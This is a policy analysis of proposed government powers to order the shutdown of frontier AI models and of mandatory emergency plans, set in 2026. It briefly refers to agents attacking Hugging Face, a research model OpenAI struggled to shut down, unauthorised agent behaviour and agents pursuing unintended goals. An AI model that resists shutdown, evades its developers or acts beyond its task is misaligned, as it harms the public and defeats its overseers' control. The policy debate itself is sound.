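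Newsom returned to the idea after the attacks of summer 2026. On 18 September he gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how to require a kill switch and how to widen incident reporting (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order itself did not require anyone to build a kill switch.

The recommendations, which Newsom published on 18 November, go further than SB 1047. They would let state officials order an immediate shutdown themselves. They also call for independent testing during training and after release, and for a power to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. The recommendations are not law, but Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

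Khari Johnson (2026) reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system. This leaves the first response to the developer, which knows its own model better than the state does, but lawmakers would have to define refusal. OpenAI was slow to stop its tests on 19 July, but it did not refuse to stop them. A law could count a company as refusing if it does not contain the system within a set time of a state warning, such as one hour.

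### Why a government might need the power

No law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down, as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Computer Weekly. OpenAI struggled to shut down its research model in July. A legal duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism would help even if no official ever ordered a company to use it.

A company may also keep a model running because other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose that stopping the model would cost its developer $40 million and its customers $10 million, while continuing carries a 5 per cent chance of $2 billion of harm to the public. The expected harm is $100 million, so stopping is worth the $50 million it would cost. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its expected loss from continuing is $10 million, less than the $40 million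 it would lose by stopping. Damage to its reputation might change that calculation, but a government could act without relying on the developer's concern for its reputation.

Governments may also have information a developer lacks. If three hospitals report wrong doses through three different suppliers, a health regulator might see the connection first. In June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

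### Vague triggers and political misuse

Under the federal bill, a system's pursuit of an unintended goal is a covered incident even if it harms nobody. An agent cancelling a follow-up appointment to shorten a waiting list might qualify. The proportionality requirement should prevent a national shutdown in response to one cancelled appointment, but a company would have to trust officials to apply it sensibly.

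Precise triggers, by contrast, can be too narrow, as California found when the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's threshold. One solution would be to let broad evidence justify a small measure, such as suspending one function for a day, and to require proof of serious harm or imminent danger for a full shutdown. The federal bill asks the secretary to consider graduated measures when writing rules about what companies must be able to do, but it doesn't tie each measure to a level of evidence.

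A vague power is also easier to misuse. An official could punish a company that had criticised the government, or spare one with friends in office. The June order gives some reason for concern, because it applied to only one company and did not explain the danger. Later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an order. Lawfare, a legal publication, described the result in October as a de facto licensing system. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether favouritism played a part. The different treatment doesn't prove that it did, since the models and the companies' responses differed.

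Courts are the usual protection, but export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies. The federal bill would improve on this by naming a court to hear challenges and requiring a report to Congress, though it sets no deadline for the report. It could also make each order expire after three days unless the secretary produced new evidence. Officials could then still act quickly on weak evidence, but they would have to justify a longer order.

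### Harm to services that depend on the model

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that shutdown orders would raise continuity problems for businesses. Suppose an order wrongly shuts down a model in 1,000 hospitals, and each postpones 20 appointments a day. If the first appeal takes a week, the hospitals will postpone 140,000 appointments. An order that expired after three days would limit the total to 60,000.

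The federal bill only partly addresses this. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. Each order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't mention the disruption the order itself would cause. Only the company could appeal, so a hospital about to lose its medication checks would have no formal say.

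An AI law could require officials to consult a health regulator and weigh the harm from a shutdown against the danger from the model before each order, much as the FDA must before it orders a recall of a controlled substance. The law could also let officials exempt a few essential uses that the fault does not affect.

### Models outside a government's reach

In September 2026, members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report that Slashdot quoted in *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* made a similar point about Fable 5, whose users could find comparable abilities in other models.

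This objection is strong when the danger is misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can use a foreign service or a downloaded model, and British hospitals would still be targets. The objection is much weaker when the model itself is faulty. If an American model is giving British hospitals incorrect dosages, blocking it in Britain would stop most of the harm there, whatever happened abroad.

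Even the United States could not stop every copy of an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that sell access to a model, but probably not to a group that only publishes one for download. Its orders also would not bind the network and electricity companies that might have to cut off a rogue agent. An old provision of US communications law lets the president shut down communication lines during a war or the threat of one, but it would be hard to justify using it against an agent with no foreign enemy behind it.

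On 19 October the British government proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill to help it understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers could be difficult to enforce against an unwilling American company.

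Countries that import their AI have to prepare for another government to order a shutdown. In June, any British organisation using Fable 5 lost it because of an American order that British ministers could not lift. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

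## Why mandatory emergency plans are contested

The strongest argument for making preparation compulsory is that a company that prepares for an AI emergency pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Mengesha explains that developers tend to spend too little on preparing for emergencies because they profit from speed and market share, while society gains from being able to absorb a shock.

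Suppose that drills, night staff and a spare copy of an older model cost a developer $30 million a year and prevent $100 million of expected damage. Without these preparations, the developer would bear only $10 million of that damage, rival developers $15 million because their customers would also become alarmed, and hospitals, patients and other outsiders $75 million. The preparations are worth more than three times their cost, but the developer loses $20 million a year by making them. A thousand hospitals could in theory pay for them at $30,000 each. But each hospital would be just as safe if the other 999 paid, and many have no contract with the developer because they buy through a supplier.

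AI developers don't know how much preparation is enough, and that uncertainty makes this problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could pay into a common fund to avert a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when nobody knew how much money would be enough, even though the players wanted the fund to succeed.

The offshore oil industry's behavior largely fits this argument. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US government's Oil Commission found that companies had spent billions of dollars on deepwater drilling technology and "essentially nothing" on dealing with a disaster. The industry started two ventures to contain spills soon afterwards, which suggests that money had not been the obstacle.

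A legal duty may not be the best remedy. Mengesha thinks openness about plans might be enough to improve coordination a good deal, and suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computing power. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) accepts that companies lack the commercial incentive to manage national security risks, but warns against burdensome regulation. Companies have also taken some voluntary steps. According to Carson's *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing access to their companies. Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the promise but wants reporting and audits to be mandatory, because a company can withdraw a promise.

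### Writing, testing, publishing and obeying

People who argue about "mandatory plans" are often arguing about different obligations.

| Obligation | What it adds | Main worry | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a plan | Staff have to think through an emergency beforehand | Paperwork | Laws in three US states make large developers describe how they respond to critical incidents |
| Test it | Evidence that people and equipment can do what the plan describes | Cost and disruption | Federal guidance recommends drills, but the three state laws don't require them |
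| Publish it | Customers and critics can find gaps | Vague wording, or help for attackers | The same three laws require a published framework |
| Obey orders under it | A government can overrule the company | Mistaken or political orders | The EU can fine a company that ignores a request to restrict a model; US proposals are not yet law |

California's bills show how easily these obligations can be confused. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build a full shutdown capability before they began training a model. An Assembly committee's version of SB 53 required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, according to the California State Assembly analysis. A developer could have complied with that version by truthfully answering no. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would go further than either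 bill by requiring companies to shut a model down when an official ordered it.

People who support one obligation often doubt another. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", whereas catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. The two papers disagree more about whether transparency is enough than about whether to require it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

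The duty to obey orders causes the sharpest disputes. In October, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given US lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against a model only if it posed an imminent, catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and argued that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the draft. The company had some reason to want a narrow power, since it had lost two models in June to an order that did not explain the danger. But under such a narrow rule, officials might have to leave a model running while it recommended fatal doses.

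A shutdown order also depends on the steps taken before it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November 2026 blog post for risk managers, points out that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, but the harder question is whether anyone has tested the procedure.

### Whether the duty belongs to hospitals, schools and utilities

One objection is that developers are the wrong people to write emergency plans. Unlike a developer in another state, a hospital knows which of its wards can manage without an AI tool. According to Center Forward (2026), a centrist policy group, a bipartisan House task force recommended in December 2024 that AI be regulated sector by sector, for example with rules on how medical providers use it to advise and treat patients. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) similarly want states to police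 harmful uses of AI and leave the national market to Congress. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

The objection is right about continuity plans, but US hospitals already have to do much of this planning. To treat Medicare patients, they generally must keep an emergency plan and run two exercises a year. The developer whose model they use has no matching federal duty, even though hospitals can't restore an older version of the model themselves. Rules for users also would not have helped Hugging Face in July, because it was not using the agents that attacked it.

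The two approaches can work together. Ted Lieu co-chaired the task force with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which puts its duties on large AI providers.

### Whether anyone understands the hazard well enough

Bailey argues for transparency on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in policies that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. AI developers also lack gauges as reliable as those on a reactor.

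Mengesha's reply draws on robust decision making, a method for people who can't agree on a forecast. Planners test each option against hundreds of possible futures and look for options that work well enough in most of them. In a much simplified, invented example, a company can make only one of two preparations. An automatic return to the earlier version would prevent 90 per cent of the harm from a bad update and none from anything else. A tested way to warn and disconnect any customer would prevent 50 per cent of the harm whatever the cause. The automatic return is better if bad updates cause 70 per cent of the harm, since it would then prevent 63 per cent of the total, but worse if they cause 40 per cent, since it would then prevent only 36 per cent. Someone unsure of the figure has good reason to prefer the second option, which prevents half the harm either way.

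Some parts of a plan, most clearly its triggers, do need a good understanding of the hazard. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up. This is a good reason for lawmakers not to write exact triggers into a statute, but a weaker reason to excuse companies from setting their own triggers and revising them after each drill.

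The Carnegie report defends SB 53 on similar grounds. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, government bodies check it, and later laws can build on what they learn. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports and another has joined Anthropic. CNAS adds that waiting for full evidence would be inadequate for many risks, because defences take time to build.

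### What the plans would cost, and whom the cost would favour

Perault and Ramaswamy object that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, require complex and costly administration. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Keeping one job filled day and night takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and staff need holidays. Three emergency roles would take 15 people, or $6 million a year if each person cost $400,000. That is 0.03 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns $60 million.

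The Assembly committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 to avoid overburdening startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million for the framework. At $500 million, the same 15 people would cost 1.2 per cent of revenue. Training a model above the laws' computing threshold costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so few of the companies covered are small. But the exemption could leave out a small company whose model serves many hospitals.

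There seems to be no public estimate of what an emergency plan would cost a frontier AI developer, but there are estimates for related rules. In 2024 CISA estimated that its proposed rule on reporting cyber incidents would cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years. Spread over about 316,000 organisations, that is roughly $400 a year each, though an organisation that suffered an incident would pay far more. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its proposed rules for high-risk AI would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, or about 4 per cent of its value. Both bodies were estimating the cost of their own proposals.

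The largest expense might be spare computing power, which would cost far more than the night staff. A developer that spends $2 billion a year on serving its models would pay about $100 million a year to keep 5 per cent more computing power in reserve for an older version. A company a tenth of the size would pay about a tenth as much, so this expense would not favour large companies in the way that the fixed cost of night staff would.

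### Conflicting state rules

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House hearing called *AI at a Crossroads* that a "patchwork" of state policies would be confusing and costly. He counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills nationwide, including about 50 in California and over 130 in New York. The count is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because it includes every kind of AI bill and legislatures reject or abandon most bills.

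State frontier AI laws are becoming more alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks across laws in California, New York and Illinois and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Where the laws differ only in strictness, a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, a report filed within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline, though the company still has to fill in several forms.

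The case for national rules is stronger against state shutdown powers than against state paperwork, because conflicting shutdown orders would be much harder to reconcile than conflicting paperwork requirements. If California ordered a shutdown while hospitals in Texas depended on the model, a developer that could not separate customers by state would have to switch it off for everyone.

Perault and Ramaswamy also make a constitutional argument, based on the clause that lets Congress regulate trade between states. Courts read this clause as limiting the states even when Congress has not acted. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California keep a law on pork sales that mostly affected farmers outside California, so a challenge to a state AI law on this ground might well fail.

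Congress could settle the matter, but its members disagree about how. In September 2026, senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Two days after Stan's story appeared, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked senators for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits, with states free to add more (letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

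### Falling behind China

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that overly restrictive rules would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations. Thierer told Congress that a patchwork of state rules would be "tantamount to shooting ourselves in the foot" just as a race with China was beginning. President Trump was more open to rules in July 2025, saying, "We want to have rules, but they have to be smart." By the following autumn, the administration still opposed strict regulation in general, but it had forced one company to withdraw two models and told others that disclosing unauthorised agent behaviour was "not optional".

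The argument that emergency duties make companies less competitive is weak against drills and much stronger against broad powers to stop a model. A company with 5,000 staff loses about 0.01 per cent of its working time if 100 of them spend two days on a drill every two years. The June order made two of Anthropic's models unavailable for 19 days, or about 5 per cent of a year. China's national emergency plan covers AI security, so planning alone would not put American companies at an obvious disadvantage.

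CNAS argues that preparing for AI disasters protects progress in AI, because a disaster could turn the public against the technology, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. The comparison is plausible but imperfect, because US utilities had already cancelled many reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

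Carson reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for slower frontier development so that safety measures could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. A rule that applied to all companies could help executives who hold this view, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers.

### Plans that exist only on paper

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for nuclear meltdowns, oil spills and nuclear war. He used the term "fantasy documents" for the many plans that had no chance of working but reassured the public and the organisations that wrote them. For example, officials had accepted oil companies' unrealistic plans for cleaning up spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989. Clarke and Perrow found a similar problem at the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, which never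 opened commercially because local officials concluded that they could not evacuate the area. Shoreham's planners had little or no experience to draw on, and plans made with so little experience are often "wildly unrealistic".

BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico is probably the best-known example. It listed walruses among the local wildlife, gave a Japanese home shopping site as an equipment supplier's web address, and contained nothing on how to deal with a deepwater blowout, according to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a watchdog group. At a hearing in 2010, Representative Edward Markey said of five oil companies' plans that "the content is 90% identical". Oil & Gas Journal's *House panel cites similarities in majors' spill plans* reported that one contractor had written all five. Sharing a contractor is one way to reduce each company's fixed costs, but it can also repeat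 the same mistakes in every plan.

The law required these plans and a federal agency approved them. But the Oil Commission found that the agency shared few of them with other agencies that had relevant expertise, invited no public comment and did not release them after approval. When the oil began to flow, the companies lacked even the response capacity they had listed. The commission therefore recommended that other agencies review the plans, that the public see them, that inspectors check that each company can carry them out, and that companies hold full-scale drills with real equipment. Similarly, an inspector could ask an AI developer to move a sample of traffic to last month's model and time the switch.

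A bad emergency plan can be worse than none. In *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) describe how risky work can begin because people wrongly believe a plan has dealt with the risk. A hacking test might go ahead because the form has a box for "response plan", even though nobody has checked that the response team can end the test.

*Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) cites research that ranked emergency response planning and written policies among the safety measures with the lowest returns, well below support from senior managers. The researchers, Matthew Hallowell and John Gambatese, asked experts how well each measure prevented injuries on building sites. Emergency planning is bound to rank low on such a test because it is meant to limit harm after something has gone wrong.

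Other studies suggest that compulsory planning can change what companies do. In the 1990s, 14 US states made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 plants and found larger falls in toxic releases where the rules applied. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also reported strong evidence that pollution prevention programmes could affect releases. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, classed written emergency response plans as the same type of regulation, because they also leave companies to decide how to manage their risks.

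The comparison is limited because a factory releases chemicals all the time and can see within months whether its plan is working. Using fewer chemicals may also save it money. An AI developer may go years without a severe emergency to test its plan, though drills provide some feedback, and being ready for an emergency brings in no revenue.

Audits help only if auditors can report bad news without losing work. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their own auditors as usual. Others got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The randomly assigned auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited cut pollution. METR took no fee for investigating the July attack, which helps its independence, but OpenAI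 still chose METR.

### Critics who think plans give false confidence

Some researchers reject mandatory plans because they think such plans do far too little. In 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five developers' policies in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The three researchers think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. They argue that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and then write as though the list were complete, whereas mature industries assume that "we have probably missed something important". They want each company to estimate the total risk, including the part it can't identify, and to stop if the risk exceeds the benefits.

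This objection still applies to events that nobody could reverse, even if a company has an emergency plan. The plan might add to the danger if it leads the company to take more risks. Suppose a plan cuts the harm from each recoverable incident by 30 per cent, but the company then runs 50 per cent more risky tests. Total harm from those incidents becomes 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times what it would be without the plan. Irreversible disasters also become 50 per cent more likely, if each test carries the same small chance of one. There is little public evidence on whether AI companies behave this way, but the documents that Hutchinson and colleagues describe would have this effect.

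The sensible response is to avoid treating an emergency plan as permission to take risks. When deciding whether a test is safe enough to run, a regulator could assume that the plan would fail. Mengesha wants more preparation but still thinks prevention should dominate where human survival is at stake, and lists false confidence among the dangers of the proposed registry of plans.

Collman and colleagues do value one kind of emergency planning, which is financial. They criticise Anthropic for removing a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. A company that would run out of money during a pause may be unable to order one, even if its emergency plan allows it.

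*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal that circulated in November 2026, also puts prevention first. It would station federal examiners inside the leading companies, on the grounds that it is too late to prevent the harm once an incident happens.

### Critics who think the rules neglect everyday harm

The opposite complaint is that catastrophe gets too much attention. SB 53 is mainly about mass casualties and enormous losses, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* pokes fun at lawmakers' concern with "semi-sentient" models that evade their developers. The November proposal also focuses on catastrophe. Its hazard levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and its examiners would deal only with national security. Neither the levels nor the examiners would cover a patient given the wrong dose or a pupil given a bad tutor.

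Even groups that care about everyday harm have accepted this order of priorities. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, signed the September letter to senators. The letter describes safety rules for children's chatbots as deserving attention but doesn't include them in the minimum requirements for a frontier AI law.

Supporters of a narrow law can reply that medical and consumer regulators already deal with ordinary harm, but this is only partly true because general chatbots mostly fall outside the FDA's rules. They can also argue that an office flooded with minor complaints might miss a serious one. That risk is a reason to sort reports by urgency, which a developer could do before passing on the serious ones.

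Developers would also use an emergency plan regularly to handle everyday faults. A developer that withdraws a faulty dosing feature has to find the affected hospitals, warn them and restore an earlier version, and it would need the same contacts and tools in a much larger emergency. But small incidents don't reliably show how a large one will begin. Dekker and Pitzer report a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 in which sites with fewer reported incidents had higher death rates, a correlation of −0.82. Some of those sites may have reported fewer of their incidents, so a regulator should be cautious about treating an AI developer's short list of incidents as a sign of safety.
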